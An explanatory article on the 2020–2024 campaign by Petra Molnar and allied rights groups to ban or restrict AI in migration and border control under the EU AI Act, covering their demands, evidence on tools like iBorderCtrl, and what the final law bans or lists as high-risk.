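# The campaign by Petra Molnar and allied groups on border technology in the EU AI Act

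## Who campaigned on border technology in the EU AI Act?

The campaign on border technology in the EU AI Act began in 2020, when rights organisations started pressing the European Union to ban or restrict artificial intelligence in migration and border control. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament held its final vote in March 2024. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who works in Toronto, wrote the study that the campaigners started from. Staff of European digital rights and migrants' rights groups then did most of the organising, and in February 2023 they went public as the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition. Like Molnar, they use "people on the move" to mean migrants, asylum seekers and refugees, whatever their legal status.

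### How the Act sorts AI, and how the EU passed it

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 lists the practices that are banned, either outright or with narrow exceptions. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet duties on testing, documentation, human oversight and registration. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses and includes a heading for migration, asylum and border control. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to little more than a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the Act leaves most remaining uses alone. A border system on neither list would therefore be exempt from nearly all of the rules, and much of the campaign was about which list a system belonged on.

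Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law like the AI Act. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each prepare an amended version. In Parliament, committees write the first draft, and for the AI Act the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees did this jointly. Negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on it. The campaigners timed their work to fit this process. They published their amendments in May 2022, a few weeks before the deadline for members of Parliament to propose changes, and released their open letter and website while the two committees were still settling Parliament's position.

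### Molnar, the Refugee Law Lab and the Monitor

Molnar had worked with migrants since 2008, first as a settlement worker and community organiser and later as a lawyer and researcher. In 2018 she and Lex Gill wrote a report on automated decision-making in Canada's immigration system. She is associate director of the Refugee Law Lab, which York University's Centre for Refugee Studies and Osgoode Hall Law School host in Toronto. According to the Refugee Law Lab's *About Us* page, its staff build datasets that make refugee decisions easier to scrutinise, and study and criticise how governments and companies use AI in migration. Her fieldwork has continued well beyond the AI Act. *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (Molnar, 2026) describes eight years of it in the Arizona desert, the Greek asylum camps and the Occupied Palestinian Territories.

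The Migration and Technology Monitor is an archive of work on border technology, with a fellowship programme for people who have migrated. The Refugee Law Lab says the Monitor began as its joint project with several partner organisations, with Molnar as administrator. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that takes part in the Monitor, credits the initiative to the Promise Institute for Human Rights at the University of California, Los Angeles, and names the Open Society Foundations as the first funder. The institute was probably one of the lab's partners, since it also supported Molnar's 2020 study. Molnar moderated the Monitor's online launch on 10 November 2020, and the speakers included Tendayi Achiume, then the UN special rapporteur on racism.

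The lab is a university research group that Molnar helps to direct, and the Monitor is a project within it that she runs. Her contribution to the campaign can appear under her own name, the lab's or the Monitor's.

### "Technological Testing Grounds"

One day before that launch, as Computer Weekly reported, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of NGOs, academics and activists, published *Technological Testing Grounds* (Molnar, 2020), the study that gave the campaign its main argument. Molnar wrote it as a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, with editors from EDRi, Homo Digitalis, Privacy International and Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe. The study helped prompt the #ProtectNotSurveil network, which all four organisations later joined.

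Molnar began the research in October 2019, but the pandemic kept her from most fieldwork until the summer of 2020. She then interviewed more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and people without papers in Brussels and several places in Greece. She also held 35 meetings and interviews with NGOs, officials, companies and academics, and used published material for the rest.

More than thirty undocumented people, most of them from Eritrea or Ethiopia, met one Sunday afternoon at L'Autre Caserne, an occupied building in Brussels, to talk about their journeys. Negasi, an Ethiopian in his twenties, described how Belgian police had handcuffed him and taken his fingerprints. The prints matched an earlier asylum claim in Germany recorded in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, and Belgium deported him to Germany. Another man, Kaleb, said he felt "like a piece of meat without a life,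 just fingerprints and eye scans". On the Greek island of Lesbos, where fire had destroyed the Moria refugee camp in September 2020, Molnar watched the authorities put up a replacement on an old shooting range, which soon held over 9,000 people.

She arranged her findings along the route a migrant might take. The technologies used before the border include drones over the Mediterranean and the Aegean, iris scans as a condition of food aid, and the extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones. At the border, she described iBorderCtrl, a pilot project in Hungary, Latvia and Greece whose developers said it could detect signs of lying in a traveller's face. The technologies used beyond the border include algorithms that help decide visa and immigration cases, and German software that analyses an asylum seeker's voice for clues to their origin. Molnar argued that immigration officers already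 have wide discretion and make biased decisions, and that automation would deepen the bias while making it harder for the people affected to find out about it and appeal.

Eurodac was in everyday use across the EU, while iBorderCtrl was a trial and ROBORDER was a research project on swarms of border-patrol robots. Molnar acknowledged that many of the people at L'Autre Caserne did not know which technologies they had met. Their testimony is good evidence of what it is like to be fingerprinted, watched and moved on, but it cannot establish how often a risk score is wrong, or that an AI system decided anybody's case. In Negasi's case, the database match was correct, and he was harmed by the way the police treated him and the rule that sent him back to Germany.

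The title refers to the study's central claim, that states and companies try out new technology at borders because they face few constraints there. Molnar observed that decisions about entry are discretionary and often secret, and that governments can invoke national security to keep them that way. People on the move have weaker legal protection than citizens and less money to go to court. No law dealt specifically with automated systems in migration, and she considered the EU's data protection rules too narrow to fill the gap. Private firms develop many of the tools and can use trade secrecy to hide how they work. She concluded that the resulting "legal black holes" were deliberate and allowed experiments that would not be tolerable elsewhere.

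The trials did take place, many of them in Greece, including one of a surveillance balloon that Frontex, the EU's border agency, announced in September 2020. The claim about motive is harder to establish. ROBORDER was part of an EU security research programme, and anyone testing a border patrol system would probably do so at a border, however strict the law. Molnar quoted Frontex's own justification from May 2020, that controlling the external borders protected Europe against health threats as well as cross-border crime. She also acknowledged that automation might bring faster decisions and shorter delays.

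She asked states to give up automated migration technologies unless independent assessors had first examined their effect on human rights, and to stop buying new automated decision systems until the existing ones complied with human rights law. She also wanted public registers, an independent body to oversee Frontex, among others, and binding rules with "red lines" around the most harmful uses. She criticized her own side too, saying that people working on digital rights did not engage enough with migration and at best included migrants as tokens.

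### From working group to coalition

In 2020, EDRi began bringing together NGOs that wanted to influence the coming AI law. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander, who worked for EDRi during the negotiations and had been one of Molnar's editors, recalled that the organisers soon saw the need for a separate group on migration. They created it to follow up Molnar's research and called it "AI migration". Its members collected cases of harm in Europe, drafted amendments and lobbied together. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, recalled that the work was still improvised at the end of 2021, with ad hoc meetings and no fixed membership.

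Rodelli said resistance was one reason the group organised properly. EU policymakers and some people in the digital rights field would tell the group that "migration is not a digital rights issue" and not a priority for the AI Act. This account comes only from the organisers, and Rodelli did not name the objectors. The objectors cannot have prevailed, because the wider coalition took up migration in its first big joint statement.

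That statement came out on 30 November 2021. Nine organisations drafted it, including EDRi, Access Now and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), and the Refugee Law Lab signed it. It covered the whole Act, from disability access to energy use. Migration came up chiefly in a call to ban systems that profile and risk-assess migrants, and in an objection to the exemption for large EU databases. Published counts of the signatories differ. Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* reproduces the text and gives a figure of 114 organisations, while Pingen (2022), in *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA*, counted 115. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists EDRi and 119 others. By May 2022 the campaigners were citing 123. The counts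 probably differ because more groups signed after publication and each publisher counted at a different time.

The working group's detailed amendments on migration followed in May 2022, and on 6 December 2022 it sent an open letter to the EU institutions and the member states. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab drafted the letter, which this time dealt only with migration. The range of signatories had also changed. Amnesty International and the digital rights groups signed alongside sea-rescue volunteers, sex workers' associations, legal aid offices on the Greek islands and a charity called Yoga and Sport With Refugees.

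The usual count for this letter, 163 organisations and 29 individuals, comes from the first list, which survives in Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*. The list in Access Now's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* has 165 organisations and 30 individuals. It adds two late signatories, the organisation Abolish Frontex and a professor, and splits an entry that had combined two groups. Both lists include two organisations twice, a Danish centre for Muslim rights and the Mexican group R3D, so the true number of organisations is slightly lower in each. AlgorithmWatch's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* has AlgorithmWatch "together with 191 organizations and individuals", which matches the first list's total of 192. Access Now's later phrase "nearly 200 organisations" appears to be the same total, with the individuals mistakenly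 counted as organisations.

That phrase comes from Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*, which announced the coalition's website on 9 February 2023. The four organisations that had drafted the December letter led the site and aimed it at the IMCO and LIBE committees. After Parliament's final vote, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) named fifteen member organisations and three academics. Besides the four founders, the members included Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, the European Network Against Racism, Statewatch and the Border Violence Monitoring Network. The coalition continued after the negotiations, and in November 2026 it launched *Digital Borders Exposed*, an online tool that maps surveillance under EU migration law.

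Molnar's own part in the campaign has to be inferred from the way documents credit her and the organisations she worked for. The footer of Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022), the paper with the May amendments, lists five drafters: Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch and the Monitor. In a timeline of its work on the Act, Access Now credits the same paper to "Petra Molnar" instead of the Monitor, along with the other four. EDRi's *Regulating Migration Tech* (2022) thanks Molnar and the Monitor separately. By December the Refugee Law Lab had replaced the Monitor among the drafters, and the coalition's member list of March 2024 includes the lab but not the Monitor. Molnar worked for both, so the people involved may not have changed.

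Molnar wrote the founding research, was one of several drafters in 2022 and publicly advocated for the amendments, but calling her the coalition's leader would overstate her role. EDRi coordinated the wider alliance, and the core group that steered #ProtectNotSurveil after the Act passed came from EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, which Chander by then directed.

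### Molnar's position in 2022

Molnar and Chander (2022) made the most radical version of the case in *The AI Act*, an opinion article for the Thomson Reuters Foundation published two weeks before Parliament's 1 June 2022 deadline for amendments. They wrote that the technology world, including its critics, should move past reform "towards abolitionism" of tools that hurt people and separate families. They asked for the Act to ban AI lie detectors, individual risk assessments that draw on personal and sensitive data, and remote biometric identification in public spaces, including at borders. They also wanted a ban on predictive analytics that help with pushbacks, in which guards force people back across a border without examining their claim to protection. But some of their demands were ordinary regulatory ones, such as adding more surveillance systems to the high-risk list, which would still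 allow states to use them.

Molnar (2022) took a milder tone in *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts*, a June 2022 policy brief for a forum run by the German Marshall Fund and two German foundations. She welcomed the proposal as the first regional attempt to govern such a wide range of technologies, and thought the high-risk label at least opened a discussion about borders. But she faulted the Commission for ignoring how migration technology can worsen racism, for offering no way to ban any of it, and for producing a text that affected communities could hardly follow.

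Molnar's brief is imprecise about what the proposal covered. She wrote that it classed migration technologies as high-risk and included predictive analytics among the types it recognised, but the Commission had listed only certain uses. EDRi had pointed out a month earlier that forecasting tools and general border surveillance were missing from the proposal, and Molnar asks for their inclusion later in the brief.

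Molnar told Coda Story during the negotiations that the campaigners did not have high hopes for the migration amendments. She said the EU had come to treat surveillance and deportation as normal, and had little incentive to regulate the border because it wanted to test tools there for possible use elsewhere. Companies also stood to make money from these projects, she said. She still called the Act a "really unique opportunity" to bring some oversight to the border.

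## Which uses of AI did the campaigners want banned or regulated, and why?

The campaigners set out their demands most fully in the amendments paper that Access Now and its four co-drafters published in May 2022. Their open letter that December repeated the main ones. *A clear and present danger* (Kilpatrick and Jones, 2022), a companion report for Statewatch, examines how the Commission's proposal would classify the border systems then in use or development.

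The proposal contained no ban aimed at migration. It listed four migration uses as high-risk: detecting a person's emotional state, assessing the risk a person poses, checking travel documents, and helping officials assess asylum, visa and residence applications. The amendments were meant to ban the first two and add several other uses to the high-risk list.

| Use of AI | Ban under Article 5 | List as high-risk in Annex III |
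|---|---|---|
| Individual risk assessment | Profiling people as security, health or irregular-migration risks | Other risk assessments in migration |
| AI polygraphs and emotion recognition | All uses in migration | None |
| Predictive analytics | Forecasts used to interdict, curtail or prevent migration | Other migration forecasts |
| Biometrics | Remote identification and categorisation in public spaces; any discriminatory categorisation | Other biometric identification in migration control |
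| Border surveillance | None | Systems that detect people at borders |
| Evidence in migration claims | None | Tools such as dialect recognition and phone data extraction |

They also asked for a recital on non-refoulement, the rule of international law against returning people to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar serious harm. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law. Finally, they proposed amending Article 83, which exempted the EU's large migration databases from the Act.

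### Individual risk assessment

The EU designed ETIAS, its travel authorisation system, to screen visitors who do not need a visa. As Kilpatrick and Jones describe it, software compares each application with police and migration databases and watch lists, and applies "screening rules". These rules are based on patterns in past overstays and refusals, national reports on security threats, and warnings about epidemics. The resulting risk indicators include age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. An applicant who matches nothing gets an automatic answer. If there is a match, staff in a central unit run by Frontex check it and national officials decide. The rules give the authorities a way to pick out people who appear in no database, and the automatic answers save officials from reading every form.

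The British Home Office used a cruder tool that sorted visa applications by nationality into green, yellow and red queues. Officials handled the red ones more slowly and examined them more closely. The list of suspect nationalities was secret. Foxglove, a digital rights organisation, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool, and the Home Office suspended it in 2020. Access Now and its co-drafters quote the Home Office as admitting that the tool had "entrenched racism and bias". Kilpatrick and Jones report only that the Home Office agreed to suspend it pending a redesign, and the quoted words sound more like the challengers'.

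Foxglove complained of a feedback loop, in which past bias shaped future decisions. Suppose 5 in every 100 applicants from each of two countries have a serious problem in their file, and officials closely read every file from the first country but only one in five from the second. They will find five problems per 100 applicants from the first country and one per 100 from the second, and software trained on their refusals will rate the first group as five times riskier. The Home Office could correct that error by closely reading a random sample of files from both countries.

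The correction would not affect the drafters' central argument that risk profiling is discriminatory by nature, because it judges people by characteristics such as nationality instead of their own conduct. They argued that leaving out the sensitive characteristics would not help much, since a person's address can reveal their probable ethnicity, and nationality can stand in for religion. They concluded that better data and more transparency could not solve the problem. They added that applicants cannot freely refuse to hand over their data, cannot see the criteria, and can hardly contest a wrong score that may lead to detention or deportation.

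Taken literally, the argument applies to much more than AI. EU visa policy already sorts people by nationality, since ETIAS is only for travellers from visa-exempt countries and other visitors need a visa. An official who checks travellers against a paper list of suspect nationalities does the same thing as the Home Office's software did. European law also often allows a rule that disadvantages one group more than others, if the rule serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. A court would therefore ask what a profile achieves and what happens to the people it picks out.

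The objection does not apply to many uses of statistics at a border. Counting arrivals to plan staffing involves no judgement of individuals, a check against a list of stolen passports concerns one document, and an earlier overstay is the traveller's own conduct. The objection is strongest when officials refuse or detain people because of a trait they cannot change and know little else about them.

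The drafters did not apply the principle consistently either. They would have allowed AI assessments of other risks under the high-risk rules, including tools that might help identify vulnerable people, although a vulnerability score can also rest on group traits. Officials would use a vulnerability score to help a person, whereas they would use the scores the drafters wanted banned to keep a person out. That difference is a better ground for a ban than the claim that all group profiling is wrong in itself.

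### AI polygraphs and emotion recognition

The campaigners argued against AI polygraphs, systems meant to detect deception, largely by questioning whether they work. The migration paper sought to ban them at borders and in asylum procedures. EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a list of all the civil society amendments, includes a broader ban on emotion recognition that exempts assistive technology for disabled people.

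iBorderCtrl, which received €4.5 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, was the campaigners' main example. A traveller would register before the journey and answer questions from an animated border guard on a screen. Software called Silent Talker tracked 38 features in the video, such as blinks, head movements and reddening of the face. A neural network then scored each second between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive, and averaged the scores for each answer. An average of +0.05 or more counted as deceptive and −0.05 or less as truthful, with anything in between left unclassified. A human guard would question the people it flagged.

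O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), who developed the iBorderCtrl lie detector, argued in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* that guards have little time for each traveller, and that human observers tire and disagree with one another. They said that screening people before they arrived would shorten the wait at the border and might improve security. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, gives the same two aims.

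The developers tested the software on 32 volunteers, each of whom packed a suitcase. The 15 truth-tellers packed ordinary holiday things and answered under their own names. The 17 liars were given false identities, and a helper added a perfume box to each of their suitcases with a forbidden item inside: a fake biohazard, soap powder standing in for drugs, or seeds. Each volunteer then answered 13 recorded questions, which a researcher played alongside a still picture of a border guard.

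The developers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one liar and one truth-teller. They did this nine times with random pairs. Average accuracy was 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers, but accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. When the training data included other footage of the people being tested, accuracy rose to about 96%, which suggests that the network was partly learning the habits of individuals. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little data and an unbalanced mix of sexes and ethnic groups.

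*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) showed why, even with these averages, most of the system's alarms would be false. If 50 of every 1,000 travellers lied, the system would catch about 37 of them. It would also flag about 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so 86% of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. For half of the flags to be correct, about one traveller in four would have to be lying.

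That makes a poor lie detector, though it could still help sort travellers. In the same example, guards would question 269 people instead of 1,000, and the share of liars among them would rise from 5% to nearly 14%. But the calculation assumes the laboratory figures would hold at a real border, and a role-play with nine test pairs cannot establish that for people who are exhausted or traumatised.

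Field trials might have settled the question. According to *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (Warin, 2019), travellers could volunteer to try the system over nine months at Hungary's border with Serbia, Latvia's with Russia and Greece's with North Macedonia. In December 2019 the results, ethics reports and legal assessment were still secret, on the grounds that publishing them would hurt the company's profits. A reporter for The Intercept (2019) who tried the system set off a false alarm, but one case is weak evidence of the error rate.

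Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, sued for the documents and obtained some of them in redacted form. In 2021 he published a communications plan in which the iBorderCtrl partners discussed how to "foster such legal reforms" as the technology would need. The Commission had maintained that iBorderCtrl was a research project with no planned deployment.

To support the wider scientific objection, the drafters cited *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. It found that people express the same emotion differently across cultures, situations and individuals, and that similar facial movements can accompany different emotions, so a scowl need not mean anger. A polygraph also relies on inferring deception from emotion, but an honest person may be just as nervous as a liar in an important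 interview. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite an earlier analysis of 158 supposed cues to deception, which found most unreliable.

O'Shea and colleagues had an answer to part of this. They agreed that no single gesture reveals a lie, and considered the research on fleeting facial expressions too weak to justify using it at borders. Their network looked for combinations of small movements, without a theory of what each one meant. The method still assumes that lying produces a pattern shared by people from different cultures, and their results varied too much from person to person to show that such a pattern exists.

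The AVATAR kiosk, which the University of Arizona developed with support from Frontex and the US Department of Homeland Security, was based on a similar idea. An on-screen agent interviewed travellers while sensors recorded their eye movements, pupils and voice, and software compared the readings with each person's baseline. The University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013) describes a five-day field test that Frontex sponsored that December. The kiosk questioned arriving passengers in their own languages and flagged some for further checks.

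The University of Arizona team argued that automated interviews would reduce long waits and the demand on staff. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told the trade site iHLS that the system's success rate was 60 to 75%, and sometimes 80%, compared with 54 to 60% for human judges, so the low end of the system's range equals the high end of the human range.

The amendments paper quotes Frontex as calling the performance of AVATAR and similar systems "dubious due to the risk of algorithmic biases". It cites both a 2019 letter from Frontex and a 2021 study written for the agency by the research organisation RAND Europe, so the words may be RAND's. Either way, Frontex had paid for a trial and had received a warning about the technology. The available evidence does not show that either system could reliably tell liars from honest travellers, which gave the drafters a stronger basis for a ban than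 they had for their other demands.

### Predictive analytics

Forecasting tools predict the movements of people, often without assessing individuals. The EU's asylum agency, then called EASO, worked on a model that drew on events in countries of origin, arrivals at the external border, past asylum decisions and social media. It was meant to estimate asylum applications a month ahead and produce medium-term scenarios. The agency wanted to warn national asylum systems early enough for them to prepare for pressure.

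The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, objected in 2019 to EASO's monitoring of social media. It warned that the agency was subjecting people to extra surveillance merely because they were, or might become, migrants. The monitoring stopped, but the forecasting research continued, and an EASO staff member co-wrote a paper on it in 2022.

Access Now and its co-drafters wanted migration forecasting to be classed as high-risk, which would require testing and oversight, because a wrong forecast can leave a country without enough reception places and some models use personal data. They wanted a ban only where authorities used forecasts to interdict, curtail or prevent migration, because such forecasts could help guards carry out pushbacks.

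Under the amendments, the same forecasting model would be a high-risk system when the asylum service used it and a prohibited practice when the coastguard used it to stop crossings. If a model predicted that 2,000 people would cross from Turkey to a Greek island the following month, the asylum service could use the forecast to open 2,000 reception places and hire doctors and interpreters. The coastguard could use it to send more patrols to the most likely route. The patrols might save lives if the crews brought people ashore and let them apply for asylum, but if the crews forced the migrants' boats back, the forecast would have contributed to a pushback.

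The drafters wrote that using forecasts to prevent movement undermines the right to seek asylum "by definition". That goes too far, because a state can police its border and still examine the claims of the people it stops. They argue more persuasively that where guards already push people back, better forecasts can help them do it more often.

A ban based on an AI system's purpose would be only partly enforceable. A regulator can check the purpose stated in a contract or tender. Frontex's tender for a social media analysis service, for example, mentioned forecasts of irregular migration to help plan its joint operations. Reuse is much harder to police, because one agency can email a forecast to another and a patrol schedule need not record why a boat went where it did.

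Official purposes also change. According to Kilpatrick and Jones, officials first justified EUROSUR, the EU's border surveillance network, as a way to save lives at sea, and later promoted it as a way to fight illegal migration and cross-border crime. Controls on sharing forecasts would probably achieve more than a ban based on purpose alone. For example, reception planners could receive monthly totals without routes or dates, and agencies could log every transfer of a forecast.

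The amendments paper also listed Centaur under predictive analytics, though the system does not forecast migration. Centaur is the Greek migration ministry's surveillance system for refugee camps on five Aegean islands. Cameras and motion sensors feed an algorithm that flags possible threats, such as weapons or unauthorised visits, to a control centre in Athens. The ministry said its aim was to detect incidents. The Greek data protection authority had already opened an investigation by the time the paper appeared.

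### Biometrics, surveillance and evidence

The drafters wanted to ban remote biometric identification in all public spaces. This means identifying people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily data against a database. They gave two Italian examples. In 2019 the city of Como installed six cameras near its railway station, in an area where migrants had taken shelter after being stopped at the Swiss border. Italy's interior ministry had bought a facial recognition system called SARI Real-Time, which it planned to use to film people coming ashore. The country's data protection authority ordered Como to suspend its system in 2020 and found the ministry's system unlawful in 2021.

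These decisions count against Molnar's description of borders as legal black holes, since the authority reached them without an AI law. Courts in Berlin and London also ruled against searches of asylum seekers' phones. But Como's cameras were already in place when the authority acted, and each ruling dealt with one practice in one country. The ban would have applied across the EU before anyone installed such a system.

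The drafters asked only that ordinary biometric identity checks be classed as high-risk. They cited British research on police use of handheld fingerprint scanners, which found that officers scanned Arab people 48 times as often as white North Europeans, relative to population. That disparity comes from whom the officers chose to stop, so a more accurate scanner would not remove it.

Germany's asylum office used software to check where applicants without passports came from. One program analysed the contacts, messages and other data on their phones. Kilpatrick and Jones report that the results matched the applicants' accounts in 98% of cases, and that the office spent €11.2 million on the technology between 2017 and 2019. They considered the searches disproportionate. The office might have replied that checks deter false claims. A high match rate is consistent with that but does not prove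 it.

Another program calculated how closely a two-minute voice recording matched known dialects. The amendments paper treats dialect recognition inconsistently, describing it as a prohibited form of biometric categorisation in one section and proposing to list it as high-risk in another.

The drafters wanted the high-risk list to include drones, sensors and other border surveillance systems that detect people, even without identifying them, because detection can push migrants onto more dangerous routes. Kilpatrick and Jones wrote that surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border had led to more deaths, but their evidence was a lawyer's remark about a correlation, which does not show that the towers caused the increase.

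Many of the systems on the drafters' list came from EU research projects, including ROBORDER's robots and FOLDOUT's sensors for finding people under trees. Kilpatrick and Jones counted 51 border projects with some element of AI between 2007 and 2020, which received just over €341 million in EU research funding. Private companies got 48% of the money. KEMEA, a Greek body overseen by the ministry responsible for the police, received almost €11.4 million, the most of any research institute.

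The total probably overstates spending on AI itself, because it includes any project with some element of AI. The report also puts funding for one project, TRESPASS, at "almost €8 billion", presumably a slip for million. Funded projects were not necessarily in use. ROBORDER, for example, still needed further testing in 2021, according to the RAND study.

### The EU databases and Article 83

Article 83 of the proposal exempted AI components of the EU's large-scale databases if the components were in place by a cut-off date, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. These databases included Eurodac, the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and ETIAS. The campaigners wanted the Act to cover the AI components of all of them, and pointed out that the databases would hold data on hundreds of millions of people.

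The campaigners took the exemption in Article 83 as an implicit admission that the systems could not meet the Act's standards, or that the EU did not want scrutiny of its own high-risk AI. In a 2021 presentation to national home affairs experts, which Kilpatrick and Jones quote, the Commission said it wanted to make sure that the new rules did not delay the databases. A transition period with a fixed end could have met that concern without an open-ended exemption. Because Article 83 took these systems outside the whole Regulation, a ban on risk profiling would not have applied to ETIAS unless lawmakers changed that article too.

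## What does the AI Act say about migration and border control?

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The position gave the campaigners much of what they had asked for. The legal study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission had not proposed any ban on emotion recognition. Parliament added one covering law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. It also voted to ban real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, whoever used it.

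Parliament did not propose to ban risk assessments of individual migrants. Its closest proposal was a ban on software that profiles people to predict offences, including administrative ones. Many member states treat irregular entry or stay as an administrative offence, so the ban might have covered some tools that score travellers for irregular migration. AI polygraphs stayed on the high-risk list, although the proposed ban on emotion recognition would presumably have covered any that inferred a traveller's feelings at the border.

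Parliament also added two migration uses to Annex III: border surveillance that detects, recognises or identifies people, and forecasting of migration movements and border crossings. It replaced the Commission's open-ended exemption for the large-scale EU databases with a deadline four years after the Act entered into force, which would have been August 2028.

### The Council's position and the trilogue

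The Council had adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the day the campaigners sent their open letter, so the letter came too late to influence it. The ministers wanted the Act to explicitly exclude military, defence and national security uses. They removed travel document checks from the high-risk list, kept migration authorities' systems out of the public register, and allowed exceptions to a rule that two people must confirm a biometric match.

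Governments gave two main reasons. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of the member states. Governments also wanted to keep sensitive operational data confidential, since a smuggler who knew which route a detection system covered could choose another. That risk is a good reason to hide locations and alert thresholds, but a weaker reason to hide a system's existence. The EU's published law on ETIAS already describes the kinds of personal traits the system uses in screening.

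Police forces lobbied for these changes too. Statewatch's April 2025 report *Automating Authority* describes how the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions in May 2022 and how the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up, lobbied privately. A document from Europol, the EU's police agency, credits the board with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and the duty to publish which systems the police use. The board had an interest in claiming success, so the document is better evidence of what the police wanted than of how much influence they had.

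Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They narrowed the emotion recognition ban so that it no longer covered law enforcement and border management, dropped administrative offences from the ban on crime prediction, and removed forecasting from Annex III. Police gained exceptions to the ban on real-time remote biometric identification. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition had tried and failed to extend the profiling ban to migration. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who spoke for the Council, called the result "an extremely delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. The institutions do not publish minutes of trilogues, so it is hard to tell what Parliament got in return for each concession.

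No ban specific to migration survived, but the final *EU AI Act* (2024) met several of the high-risk demands wholly or partly.

| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban risk profiling of individual migrants | No; high-risk | No; high-risk |
| Ban AI polygraphs in migration | No; high-risk | No; high-risk |
| Ban emotion recognition in migration | Yes, in border management | No; high-risk |
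| Ban forecasts used to stop migration | No; high-risk | No; not listed |
| Ban remote biometric identification in public spaces | Yes, for real-time use | Partly; law enforcement only, with exceptions |
| Ban discriminatory biometric categorisation | Yes | Partly; inferring race, religion and some other traits |
| List other risk assessments as high-risk | Partly | Partly; only risks that a person poses |
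| List other migration forecasts as high-risk | Yes | No |
| List other biometric identification as high-risk | Yes | Mostly; not travel-document checks |
| List border surveillance that detects people as high-risk | Yes | Yes |
| List tools that assess evidence as high-risk | Yes | Yes |
| Apply the Act to the EU databases | Within four years | By the end of 2030 for existing systems |
| Add a recital on non-refoulement | Yes | Yes |

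### Which bans apply at the border

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers border guards as employees, but not the travellers they check. Using these systems on travellers is allowed but classed as high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition under biometrics. Article 50 also requires officials to tell travellers that the system is operating, unless the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

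The ban on crime prediction, Article 5(1)(d), covers AI assessments of a person's risk of committing a criminal offence that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Customs officers could not use AI to label a traveller a probable drug smuggler based on a profile alone, though a visa officer could still use it to label an applicant a probable overstayer. Annex III separately lists irregular-migration risk scores as high-risk, which suggests that lawmakers meant to allow them, even in member states where irregular entry is a crime and the wording of the ban might seem to cover them.

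Several of the Act's general bans apply to border agencies. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include nationality or region of origin, so the ban does not clearly cover software that guesses an asylum seeker's origin from a voice recording. Article 5(1)(e) bars agencies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage.

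Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote biometric identification only in publicly accessible spaces and only for law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of crime and threats to public security. Under Recital 19, such spaces "should not include prisons or border control". The ban therefore does not cover guards who match live camera images against a watch list at passport control, although the Act classifies their system as high-risk.

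An airport can contain both kinds of space. If police scanned faces in a public departures hall to find a suspect, the ban would apply unless the search met an exception, such as locating a person suspected of a listed serious crime. Those exceptions normally require prior approval from a court or an independent authority. A beach where migrants land is harder to classify because, under the recital, it must be judged case by case. However the beach is classified, a camera system used there purely for immigration control would not count as law enforcement. EU data protection law would still apply, and the Italian authority used data protection law against the cameras in Como.

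### The four migration uses in Annex III

Point 7 of Annex III covers systems that public authorities or EU bodies use, or that others use on their behalf, for four purposes:

- (a) as polygraphs or similar tools;
- (b) to assess a risk posed by a person who intends to enter or has entered a member state, including a security, health or irregular-migration risk;
- (c) to help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits and related complaints, including the reliability of evidence;
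- (d) to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control, except when verifying travel documents.

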